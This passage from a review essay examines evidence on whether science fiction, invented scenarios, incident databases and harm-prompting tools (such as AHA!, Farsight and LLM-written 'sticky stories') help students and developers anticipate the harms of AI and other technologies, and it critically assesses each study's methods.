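The most important criticism came from one of the instructors, Morgan Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, who warned that speculation can reinforce stereotypes unless a teacher guides it carefully. Ames had previously worked as a user experience designer, and when her colleagues had to imagine a user, they almost always imagined a middle-class white person. The students' episodes gave some support to her concern. Many dealt with inequalities of wealth and power and some with gender, but none of the examples the instructors described involved race. Most of the instructors also said they had few students of colour.

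This is a serious limitation for safety because the people a product harms are often unlike the people who build it. A more varied group would help. One instructor cited a particularly strong episode from a group that included a non-binary student who had thought a great deal about unfairness. Talking to people outside the class would probably help more, though it takes longer than an afternoon exercise with a slide template.

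Neil Ernst, who used the exercise at the University of Victoria in Canada, warned that asking students to imagine facial recognition as a future dystopia could upset those from countries where the secret police already use it. Those students could also tell the class how such a system works in practice, if they felt safe doing so.

### Story outlines in a security course

*Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) describes a longer exercise in a ten-week computer security course at the University of Washington. Kohno and Johnson adapted it from a method in which engineers write a story about a technology they are designing, then revise the design based on what they learn.

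Students worked in groups of up to three. Each group chose an emerging technology that somebody might want to attack, and considered the best and worst things that could happen if many people used it. They then wrote an outline of a story, because Kohno and Johnson thought that most of the learning happens in the planning. The outline had five parts:

1. The opening introduces the characters, their society and the technology.
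2. An unexpected effect of the technology, such as a new risk, changes the direction of the story.
3. The characters deal with the consequences.
4. They find out what would have to change to solve the problem.
5. The ending explores what follows from that solution.

Finally, the students wrote two or three pages on how their understanding of the security issues had changed and how they would design the technology differently.

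Kohno and Johnson give the example of a wireless monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's blood sugar over the internet. An engineer might think first about hackers, but a student planning a story has to imagine the family's daily life. The student may then ask what an abusive parent would do with the monitor, or what happens when a software fault wrongly convinces a parent that the child is in danger. The child might also want to hide the condition from friends, or eat a biscuit without anyone knowing.

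The course also taught threat modelling, in which engineers systematically list who might attack a system and how. Kohno and Johnson point out that this is useful only when someone realises that a product might need it. They hoped that stories would give students the habit of checking whether it does. They also thought that threat modelling could miss the social meaning of a solution. For example, engineers using it might recommend tattooing a password on patients with wireless implants, so that they always have it with them, without realising that the tattoo could remind some of them of concentration camps. But that example came from earlier research on what patients with implanted heart devices thought about security, so asking patients is another way to discover such problems.

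The only evidence for the exercise is again students' comments and the teachers' own observations. Many students enjoyed it, while some had not expected so much creative writing in an advanced computing course. Kohno and Johnson also recognised that an outline can explore only one or two issues in depth and may leave out the one an attacker exploits. They suggested replacing the single plot with several short scenes, which would make the exercise more like an ordinary list of hazards, except that each hazard would involve a person.

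### A class with real incidents

The AI Incident Database, inspired by an American database of aviation accidents, collects reports of AI systems that have caused or nearly caused harm. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, tested it in a class at Carnegie Mellon University, when it covered more than 400 incidents. They argue that developers fail to imagine harms partly because they don't know about earlier ones. In 2015, for instance, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 Meta's labelled videos of Black men as being about primates. A developer who knew about Google's failure could easily have thought to check for a similar one.

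During an 80-minute class, each student looked through ten incidents and chose one. They recorded what had gone wrong, who was partly responsible, who might have been harmed and how anyone had dealt with it. Teams of four then searched for a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report. Students completed one questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it.

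Thirty students completed both. Before the class, fairness and safety were the values they most often considered urgent. Afterwards, more of them chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Two thirds said working with the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated.

The change in priorities may not be an improvement in judgment. Feffer and colleagues suspect that it happened because the database contains so many reports of incidents such as self-driving car crashes. The database relies heavily on journalism, and a crash is more likely to make the news than a faulty program that rejects a thousand job applications. True stories, like fiction, can therefore mislead students about how common different harms are, but they have the advantage of teaching students about failures that actually happened.

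After the class, five of the 10 students who had previously studied AI ethics considered accountability the most urgent value, compared with one of the 20 who had not studied it. If earlier training made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. However, Feffer and colleagues examined several groupings and caution against drawing firm conclusions from such a small class. If the pattern is real, students may need some instruction before they can see that an incident was also a failure of oversight.

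The class was better at showing students that harm occurs than at teaching them what to do about it. Most still thought machine learning experts had a crucial role in preventing harm, but they had no clearer idea of how to fill that role. One student concluded that many engineers had known about the risks and done nothing until the media raised them. In Rest's terms, that is a failure of motivation, which knowing about more incidents would not correct.

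In this study, students reported their priorities before and after the teaching, so it is somewhat more informative than the reports on the fiction courses. But it had no comparison group, and two of the three researchers taught the course. The results don't show whether teaching with real incidents works better or worse than teaching with science fiction.

Incident reports can only cover harms that have already happened, and invented episodes are limited by what their writers know. A teacher could combine the two by having students read ten incident reports and then write an episode in which one of the incidents recurs in a product that does not exist yet, which would also give them practice in analogy.

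### Ethics teaching in science and engineering

Results from other ethics courses suggest what science fiction courses could reasonably achieve. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* (2024) describes the effects of ethics training across science, engineering and the corporate sector as "modest at best" in most studies, but adds that recent reviews suggest improvement. Many evaluations leave out basic information about their methods, which makes it hard to tell why some courses do better.

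Antes and colleagues (2009) combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes in the sciences and found a modest overall effect. The more successful programmes discussed cases, gave students practice in making decisions, and ran as separate seminars instead of within other courses. Watts and colleagues (2017) included many newer studies in their meta-analysis and found that courses had become more effective. Neither result is specific to fiction, since a case can describe only real events.

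A later meta-analysis, *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, used 75 effects from 30 studies to test eleven hypotheses about what works. It found that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately, which supports Rest's view that sensitivity, judgment and conduct are distinct. Training worked best when students became emotionally involved in deciding how to handle a problem, and was less effective when discussion was mainly intellectual. This favours the role-play at Carleton over a purely theoretical comparison of utilitarianism and deontology. But research integrity training deals mostly with problems such as plagiarism and invented data, where the researcher usually knows that something is wrong, whereas a programmer may not know that a product will injure someone.

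Diane Horton and colleagues have studied ethics modules inside ordinary computing courses. According to Burton and colleagues, Horton's 2022 study found that such modules improved ethical reasoning, and a 2023 study concluded that more exposure is not always better. Similarly, additional sessions of empathy training did not bring larger effects. A department considering a semester of science fiction should therefore compare it with a much shorter module, as well as with no teaching.

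Few researchers have checked whether ethics classes change what students do. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, though Schwitzgebel considered the research too limited for any conclusion. Since then, Schwitzgebel and colleagues have run two randomised trials, one a direct replication of the other. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* (2024) reports that classes on the ethics of eating animals led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant.

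Ethics teaching can therefore change conduct, at least when it concerns one familiar choice. As in the trials of *Night Shift*, the researchers counted one specific decision. The students could also easily tell when the question arose, because the restaurant's menu showed which dishes contained meat.

### Engineers surveyed years after a course

*Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities* (Mazzola, Roy and Edwards, November 2026) surveyed 65 people who had taken an ethics elective at Virginia Tech between 2010 and 2020, and a comparison group of 68 people from the same graduate programme who had not. There was a long delay between the course and the survey. However, the participants were mostly environmental engineers, and the course used true stories, especially the contamination of drinking water with lead in Washington, DC, and Flint, Michigan.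 Its teachers and students had helped to expose officials who misled the public about the contamination in both cities.

| Question | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank of interactions with people their work may affect, among nine career priorities | 4th | 6th |
| Median estimate of the share of professionals in their field who are unethical | 25% | 15% |
| Said they had knowingly behaved unethically | 35% | 13% |

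All three differences remained after adjustment for gender, professional experience, highest degree and year of enrolment. However, people who chose a course called "Engineering Ethics and the Public" probably already cared more about the public, and nobody surveyed them beforehand. The response rate was also higher for the course (40 percent) than for the comparison group (21 percent).

The admissions of unethical behaviour are especially hard to interpret. Mazzola and colleagues think the course may have taught people to recognise minor wrongdoing that others overlook, which would mean their ethical sensitivity had improved. They also acknowledge that hearing about so much misconduct could have made it seem normal. Hospital incident reports are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing both groups the same descriptions of conduct and asking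 which are unethical.

The higher estimate of unethical colleagues, 25 percent rather than 15, is also ambiguous. A semester of studying cover-ups might have made the estimate more realistic, or the vivid cases might have pushed it too high. Nobody knows the true share, so the survey cannot show whose judgment was better.

The gap between the groups was largest among those who enrolled from 2018 to 2020, both in the priority they gave to people affected by their work and in how important they considered listening to the public. The course's influence may fade after a few years at work, as the effect of *Night Shift* faded within months. But in 2018 the teachers also added historical cases, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, so the newer version of the course may have been more effective.

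When the former students chose the two assignments that had meant most to them, 60 percent picked a mock press conference that took three to five hours, and 51 percent picked a final project that took about 40 hours. In the press conference, students play the officials who faced an angry public in Washington in 2004. They receive the facts the agencies had at the time, and the teachers ask the questions people asked at the real event. Each student has to decide whether to admit fault, play down the danger or expose another agency's mistakes.

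Afterwards the students watch recordings of the real officials. They are often surprised by how similar their own answers were, and that they had knowingly deceived the public to protect colleagues in other agencies. They did this in an ethics class, where they presumably knew what their teachers thought of the officials. A computing course could do the same with a software release by giving students the test results, a deadline and a manager who wants to know whether the product is safe.

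## Experiments on stories and the anticipation of AI harms

Unlike the students at that mock press conference, who know that something has gone wrong, people who build an AI system have to work out what might. Harm anticipation means naming, before a system's release, the ways it could hurt people. A few recent experiments have tested whether stories help with this. The researchers describe a system, show some participants a story about it, and count the kinds of harm that everyone names. They have no list of right answers, whereas the designers of *Night Shift* knew which patients a doctor should transfer.

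### Two stories about a health system

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to the question, reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. (They are a different group from the one that ran the neurology trial in Henan.) They recruited 45 people, most of them with a background in computing, through university mailing lists and community forums, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three conditions.

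Everyone filled in part of a model card, a short document that describes what an AI system is for and what could go wrong with it. They had to list at least two good uses and two bad ones. The first group did this without a story. The second group first read two stories about the same system, one in which it helps someone and one in which it does harm. The third group discussed such stories for about 15 minutes with a panel of experts, such as a doctor and an AI engineer, all played by a language model. In the second and third groups, each person's stories were about one of three systems: one that infers mood from video of a person's face, one that listens for trouble in the homes of people with dementia, and one that estimates the carbohydrates in a photographed meal.

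A language model also wrote the stories. Zhao and colleagues collected 38 ideas for health products from *Wired* articles, company descriptions and medical papers. For each idea, the model produced ten scenarios that specified who uses the system, who is affected, what benefit they expect and how it fails. The model then acted out a scenario, writing each character's speech, actions and private thoughts and tracking what the software displayed. Finally, it condensed the record into about five sentences.

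In one example, a therapist meets a student called Jordan by video. Software scans Jordan's face before the session and reports a low risk of depression. Jordan is suicidal but has learned to hide distress behind a smile. The therapist trusts the score, skips the usual questions about suicide and offers advice on managing time. An engineer could act on this story by testing the software on people who mask their feelings, or by making sure therapists always ask the questions, even when the score is low.

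Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers using a list of harms adapted from work by Renee Shelby and others. The table shows how often each group named each of the 17 types of harm that came up.

| Type of harm | Example | No story | Read stories | Discussed stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse health or well-being | A stigmatising risk score causes distress | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Loss of service or benefit | The tool works less well for some patients | 15 | 14 | 10 |
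| Privacy violation | The system reveals a condition someone had kept private | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Loss of control | Automated prompts steer a patient's choices | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Lost opportunity | Some people get less access to diagnosis | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stereotyping | The system relies on a crude picture of a group | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Alienation | Advice that ignores a person's needs causes frustration | 1 | 3 | 6 |
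| Erasing a social group | The training data leave the group out | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Information harm | The system spreads false health advice | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alienating a social group | The system ignores how a culture understands illness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic loss | A biased score raises insurance costs | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Demeaning a social group | The system treats some patients as less deserving | 0 | 0 | 3 |
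| Cultural harm | Western medicine crowds out local practices | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Violence using technology | An abuser tracks a partner through a health app | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extra work | Patients have to correct the system's errors | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Political and civic harm | A community loses its say over health policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Treating social categories as fixed | The system assumes that identity determines risk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
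| **Total** | | **62** | **69** | **68** |

### Measuring the spread

Zhao and colleagues compared the groups using Shannon entropy, a single number that measures how evenly answers are spread over categories. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the categories, where *p* is the share of answers in a category. For example, if a small group names eight harms, four about privacy, two about stereotyping and two about cost, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

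| Type | Share of answers (*p*) | log₂(1/*p*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stereotyping | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The entropy is 1.5 bits. It would be 0 if all eight answers concerned privacy, and 2 if the group had named four types twice each. With 17 types, the maximum is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits.

The entropy of the answers was 2.33 bits in the group without a story, 2.93 in the group that read stories, and 3.70 in the group that discussed them. The answers were as varied as if the groups had named 5.0, 7.6 and 13.0 types equally often, respectively (2 raised to the power of the entropy).

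The change in the discussion group is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, although the published test doesn't establish this. The test gives a *t* statistic of 686 for a comparison of 30 people. That is implausibly large, probably because the test treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the data as new observations. A rough calculation from the table puts the discussion group about eight standard errors above the group without a story, and the reading group between three and four. Both figures are too high because the calculation treats every answer as independent, although each person gave four or five. The effect of reading alone is less certain than the discussion group's result.

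### What a wider spread is worth

The stories hardly increased the number of harms people named, but they changed the mix of types. People named an average of 4.1 harms without a story, 4.6 after reading and 4.5 after discussion. The three most common types made up 79 percent of the answers without a story, 61 percent after reading and 43 percent after discussion. (The paper's abstract attributes the 79 percent to privacy and well-being, but the figure also includes loss of service.) People who had discussed stories named privacy violations 8 times and damage to health 11 times, compared with 14 and 20 times in the group without a story.

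For a health product, this could be a poor trade-off. If one group points out four times that a faulty dose could kill a patient, and another names four different minor annoyances, the first group scores 0 bits of entropy and the second scores 2. Entropy doesn't measure which list a safety engineer would prefer. Most of the discussion group's extra range also came from types that only a few answers mentioned, and four of the 17 types came up only once.

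Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how serious or plausible the harms were. They argue that breadth matters more before anyone has built the system, because people who start with a few familiar risks may never look further. That is a reasonable defence of using stories for brainstorming, provided someone later decides which harms deserve attention. Stories also widened the range of benefits people named, from 2.41 bits to 3.24 after reading and 3.87 after discussion, so they did more than make participants pessimistic.

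Some of the variety may have come from answers that had little to do with health. To show that stories made people think about individuals, Zhao and colleagues quote one participant on a recruiting program biased against women and another on fake explicit videos. Both problems are real, but knowing about them would not help someone building a carbohydrate counter.

Participants may also have repeated harms they had just read about, rather than learned to imagine them. The instructions for generating scenarios listed race, culture, consent and misuse as things to consider, along with what the AI might misread because of a person's identity. Among people who had only read the stories, mentions of stereotyping then rose from two to seven, and mentions of the erasure of social groups rose from none to four. A one-page list of the 17 types of harm, with an example of each, might have raised the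 entropy even further, but no group received one.

The discussion makes the result harder to interpret. More than half of the total increase appeared only when people talked to the simulated panel, whose moderator asked ethical questions and whose software offered "what if" prompts. No group had the discussion without the stories. Both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm, and their sessions were longer. The discussion group's sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for the group without a story.

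Two coders sorted the answers into types and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random sorting mistakes would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups, because they scatter concentrated answers more than answers that are already scattered. Biased sorting could have widened it, for instance if the coders knew which answers came from people who had discussed stories.

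The 17 types are also only those that somebody named, out of a full list of 21. Environmental damage and wider economic harms, such as lost jobs in health care, are on the list but do not appear in any group's results. The researchers took no later measurement, so the benefit might have vanished by the following week, like much of the empathy that students gained from *The Doctor*.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 participants simulated by a language model and got the same pattern, with entropies of 1.84, 2.21 and 3.16. This adds little, because a model that has just processed more varied text will tend to produce more varied text, whether or not an engineer would.

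To score such an experiment properly, a researcher could choose a little-known system that has been in use for several years, give participants only a description written before its release, and compare the harms they name with those that later occurred. Also counting the named harms that never occurred would show whether stories improve foresight or just lead participants to list more harms. Incident databases already contain much of the material needed, though they miss harms that nobody reported.

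### Filling in a grid

Other researchers have tried prompting people with much less narrative. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that builds a grid for a proposed system, with a row for each person or group the system might affect, such as a job applicant, a hiring manager or the applicant's family, and a column for each way it might go wrong. For every cell, the tool writes a sentence or two that puts the reader in that position. In a typical one, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected and completes the phrase "you may be harmed because".

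The grid makes people consider both missed cases and false alarms. The story about Jordan shows software missing a suicidal student, but a reader might not ask what happens when it flags a healthy one. Buçinca and colleagues found that people described more harms involving demeaning treatment when software for policing online posts failed to catch abuse, and more lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. Telling people that an error was severe or repeated did not significantly change the kinds of harm they named, perhaps because the wording barely changed.

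The team tested the grid on five systems, using 98 paid online workers and GPT-3, an early language model, to complete the sentences. Only 7 percent of the 4,113 answers were nonsense or described no harm. People and the model together produced more kinds of harm than either alone. For software that diagnoses disease, people produced an average of 8.2 kinds of harm per affected party, the model 7.7, and the two combined 11.0. But the combined set contained twice as many answers, and six answers from people alone would also include more kinds of harm than three. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from using the model rather than from having more answers.

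Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results, and all found harms that made sense and that they thought they would have missed. Some worried that the tool replaces the difficulty of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. With a list of thousands of possible harms, a team still has to use its safety judgment to decide which ones matter.

### Prompts from real incidents

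*Farsight* (2024), by Zijie Wang and colleagues, describes a tool that works while a developer is writing instructions for a language model. It retrieves news reports of incidents relevant to the planned product and suggests who might use it, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. The developer can edit these suggestions. In the evaluation, 42 people wrote or selected 895 different possible harms.

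The researchers also had raters judge the likelihood and severity of the harms, which Zhao's group did not do. One participant suggested that an email summariser might leak data from other people's messages. Three raters scored the likelihood of this harm at 3, 1 and 2 out of 4, and its severity at 4, 4 and 2. Such ratings give a team a starting point for setting priorities, but ratings that differ this much are a weak guide to what will happen.

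*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) goes further in matching new products to old failures. It presents a system that compares a product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as technology, users and setting, and shows the closest matches. The system then generates a short scenario in which a similar failure happens in the new product. For a digital wallet, it found a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. Although the two products look different, both store things their users want to keep private.

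Such a tool automatically shows the relevant incident during a design review, which provides the hint that people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments often needed.

The evidence that the system improves judgment is still weak. Tang and colleagues asked 21 graduate students and researchers to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the system, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and rigour. But people usually prefer a second draft, and the study had no group that revised its plans without the system. The language model GPT-4o judged the system's incident matches better than those of a simpler search in 86 percent of comparisons, but the same model had labelled the training examples. Human judgments agreed with GPT-4o's in 86 percent of the 50 comparisons checked.

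### Forms and codes

To anticipate harms, companies more often use a form than a story. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies and worked with them and 16 specialists to design a form that contains no story. Its 16 questions cover the project, the people it might affect, and the harm that could come from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Researchers then consider how likely and how large each harm is, whom it would affect and when, and choose which to deal with first. These steps cover more of safety judgment than naming harms alone.

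Fifteen interns at a large American company tried the form on their own projects for a week, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. They rated it 4.1 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects. One, who was designing a tool for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm, then noticed unintended consequences and planned to change the design. These are again the participants' own opinions, with no comparison group. But they show that a plain question can also reveal a problem nobody had noticed, so a story must work better than that to be worth the effort of writing.

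In a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams completed one of three existing impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. In one version, the chatbot interviewed job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

A specialist told Deng and colleagues that completed forms in the specialist's organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. This resembles one explanation for the effect of the San Diego overdose letters, that clinicians take more care when they feel watched. A company that wants its engineers to think harder about harm might achieve more by telling them who will read their answers than by giving them a better prompt.

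Reading a professional code takes even less imagination. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave eleven short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Explicitly telling participants to consider the code had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. A study of this size could have missed a small benefit, and the dilemmas presented problems that participants would otherwise have had to notice themselves. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect that circulating a code will change what developers do. The experiment did not test stories, so it does not show that one would succeed where the code did not.

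### Writing the story

Some methods ask people to write the fiction themselves, as in the Black Mirror Writers Room. Judgment Call, a card game that Stephanie Ballard and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has players write very short pieces. According to Buçinca and colleagues, cards prompt each player to write an imaginary review of an AI product from a particular person's point of view, with a particular ethical principle in mind. A player might write as a rental applicant whom the software rejected without giving a reason. Reviews suit this exercise because product designers already read them, and disappointed customers usually say what went wrong.

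David Widder and colleagues used a game of this kind to study how teams discuss AI ethics, but they doubted that its hypothetical settings would change much in practice. A developer who can freely criticise an imaginary product may still find it risky to criticise the one the team has to ship.

Scenario-writing produces longer stories and usually more of them. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), by Kimon Kieslich and colleagues, used it to explore how generative AI, which produces text and images, could affect the news. Scenarios can predict what will happen, explore what could happen, or describe how to reach a goal. Kieslich's group chose to explore plausible futures. This avoids some of the trouble with treating fiction as evidence, as long as readers remember that the scenarios aren't predictions. Collecting scenarios from many authors also helps, because readers see several futures instead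 of one.

In later work, a language model wrote the stories. The instructions in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) ask for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, that shows AI doing harm in the news media. The model must not offer solutions, analyse the problem or let the characters reflect on it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has a model rewrite such stories as though a new rule were in force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying articles written by AI.

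Comparing two versions of a story is better than using a single frightening one, because both versions are vivid and only the policy is supposed to differ. But whether the policy works in the story depends on what the model writes. A label on a fake article will look effective if the model writes that readers heed it and useless if the model writes that they ignore it. People who compare the versions are therefore judging the model's untested prediction, and evidence about how real readers treat labels would have to come from somewhere else.

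### Developers and their own projects

Most of these studies used students, paid online workers or people who already cared about AI ethics. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach developers who did not already care. They had observed a technology organisation for about 22 hours and found that data scientists mostly ignored its forms and training on responsible AI (RAI). When asked about possible concerns, one immediately replied that the project had none.

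The researchers suspected that these developers had heard the same few examples too often, such as the biased hiring program, which seems irrelevant to somebody who forecasts demand for spare parts. They therefore built a program that generates what they call "sticky stories", drawing on a popular business book about what makes ideas memorable. A language model reads a description of the developer's own project, lists the people the project could affect, including unexpected ones, and writes a story for each combination of person and harm. The program then prioritises unusual stories, adds concrete detail and selects the two most severe.

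In one story, a company uses AI to schedule maintenance for its lifts. David is the only employee who needs the accessible lift, so the software records little use and keeps delaying its repairs. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours. This hazard is easy to miss, but an engineer can easily test for it by checking how long the system delays repairs to equipment that few people use but somebody depends on. The story continues with viral posts, a government investigation and millions of dollars in costs. Each added event makes the exact sequence less likely, although readers may find it more convincing.

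To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine learning, to avoid attracting only people interested in ethics. Each participant looked for harms in their own project. They all did the first task without stories. For the second, which concerned a different kind of unfairness, the researchers randomly gave them either sticky stories or generic ones of similar length.

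| Average per person | Generic stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm in the first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Categories after both tasks | 1.54 | 2.19 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task and added more than four times as many new categories. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because that group had named fewer categories at first and so had more left to find. By the end, it had named 0.65 more categories per person than the comparison group. The difference in new categories remained significant after adjustment for the first task and for participants' experience.

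A language model that mostly agreed with human raters judged every sticky story to be concrete, compared with only 2 percent of the generic ones. The trial therefore comes fairly close to comparing stories with plain statements of harm, and the stories worked better. But the sticky stories were also more surprising (78 percent against 35) and more severe (99 against 68), so any of these qualities could explain the result, and a surprising harm described in plain words might have worked as well.

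The extra time is harder to interpret because some of it went on reading. Participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one read five and spent 31 minutes on the task. A researcher was also present while participants thought aloud, which probably made them more diligent than they would be filling in a form alone.

Participants' comments while they worked give some idea of how the stories helped. One developer of coding tools first dismissed the subject and called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". The developer then recognised a less dramatic fault behind it, that a model could work badly on code written by people who don't use English. This is what Wei Dai meant by fictional insight, where an unlikely plot leads to a likely problem. By contrast, one reader of the generic stories asked whether they could copy one into the form.

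The five participants who were already committed to responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but a difference would make sense if stories mainly provided motivation, which is separate from noticing and judging in Rest's model. In that case, experiments on volunteers from ethics courses would underestimate how much a good story can help a sceptical colleague.

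Like Zhao's group, Nahar and colleagues counted categories of harm but did not assess how likely each was. Their generator is designed to pick severe and surprising events, which are rarer than ordinary ones in most systems. A team that fixed only the problems in its two stories could neglect a common fault that is too dull to make a good story.

Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six who had seen sticky stories described changes at work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking training data more strictly. Of the three who had seen generic stories, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had passed on ideas from the study to colleagues and planned to do more. People who have made changes are more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported. A larger trial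 inside a company could check participants' reports against records of changes to tests, training data and release dates.

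## Interviews, surveys and case reports on how fiction influences professionals

In the experiments described so far, a teacher or researcher chose the story and gave people a task based on it. Most doctors and engineers get far more fiction on their own, from novels and television, much of it years before they take an ethics course. If this fiction affects their work, a course may have to correct what they have already picked up. The evidence for such effects consists of interviews, counts of references and case reports. These can suggest how fiction might matter, but they can't separate its effect from other influences on the same people.

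### What AI researchers say about their reading

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about the books they read for pleasure. They call the work a pilot study. They combined the interviews with earlier evidence and identified six areas in which literature plays a role. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you…* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of each.

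| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a network technology team think about a "cooler interface" |
| Choice of career | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to work on robots that reason |
| Community | A major research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Communication | Researchers use *The Terminator* to explain what their work is not like |
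| Ethical thinking | One researcher credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with helping to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness |
| Imagining social futures | Banks's Culture novels describe a society run by benevolent machines |

Most of these influences are modest. *Neuromancer* gave the network team a thought about how the result might look, but not its research ideas. Dillon concludes that stories very rarely inspire an invention directly, and that famous examples often turn out to be wrong. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did spend six months trying to help design a space elevator like the one in Clarke's fiction, but the attempt failed.

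Only the last two areas in the table have much to do with safety judgment, and the evidence for those two is the researchers' own opinion. Reading *Madame Bovary* may well have made the person who valued it more thoughtful, but checking this would require finding a decision that the novel changed, and the interviews weren't designed to do that.

People are also poor judges of what shaped their careers. Fleischmann and Templeton, in *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, interviewed 14 scientists and engineers at a NASA centre and found ten groups of influences on their choice of work. Science fiction was one, alongside the space programme, the job market, family and luck. They warn that such childhood influences are often impossible to tell apart. Neither study included people who loved Asimov as children but went into non-technical work, so neither can show whether reading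 him makes a technical career more likely.

The researchers' use of *The Terminator* shows that experts don't simply absorb what they watch. Many of Dillon's interviewees had to deal with such stories when they talked to the public, sometimes by explaining why the stories misrepresent the science. But someone who has explained many times that the film is nonsense might become too quick to dismiss a serious argument that resembles it, though the interviews provide no evidence either way.

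Dillon worries more about who feels they belong in the field. One researcher took the naming of communal areas after writers as a signal that it was important to read them. The interviews suggest that the stories AI researchers share may come mostly from white Anglo-American men, so these stories could help some people fit in and exclude others. A team whose members all grew up on the same few stories may also overlook the same hazards.

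### References in computing papers

Unlike interviews, published papers provide a record that does not depend on memory. In *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) searched the digital library of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, for papers with the phrase "science fiction" anywhere in their text and found 1,647. Jordan classified a random sample of 500 by type of paper and reason for mentioning science fiction. Because both classifications required interpretation, a second person also rated 125 of the papers.

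Science fiction was a niche topic in computing research. References to it appeared mainly in opinion papers, and authors most often used them for inspiration. They mentioned films more often than written works and kept returning to the same mostly Western classics, including works by Asimov and Clarke, *Neuromancer*, *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

A reference is weak evidence of influence, because an engineer may finish a speech recogniser and then mention HAL to liven up the introduction. Fiction can also influence work that doesn't cite it. The team that wanted a cooler interface had no need to cite Gibson. Jordan's search would also miss a paper that discussed HAL without using the words "science fiction". The count is therefore better evidence of which stories computer scientists expect their readers to recognise than of how those stories affected anyone's work.

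The concentration in opinion papers still matters because researchers use such papers to argue about where a technology is going and what could go wrong. A familiar plot may therefore have more effect there than in a paper that reports measurements.

### What computing students bring to class

de Meireles and Silva, in *Using Science Fiction to Discuss Ethics in Software and Information Systems*, surveyed software engineering students aged 19 to 21 in a computing ethics course at the Federal University of Lavras in Brazil. Earlier studies had mostly asked whether fiction works as a teaching tool. De Meireles and Silva wanted to know which stories students already had in mind before the teaching started.

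Most students named no more than three works. Together they named 33, of which 16 were films and only one was a book, *The Hunger Games*. The list included *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, as well as *Power Rangers* and the children's film *WALL·E*. All the students said they read little, so teachers, at least on this campus, probably can't assume that a computing class knows Asimov's robot stories.

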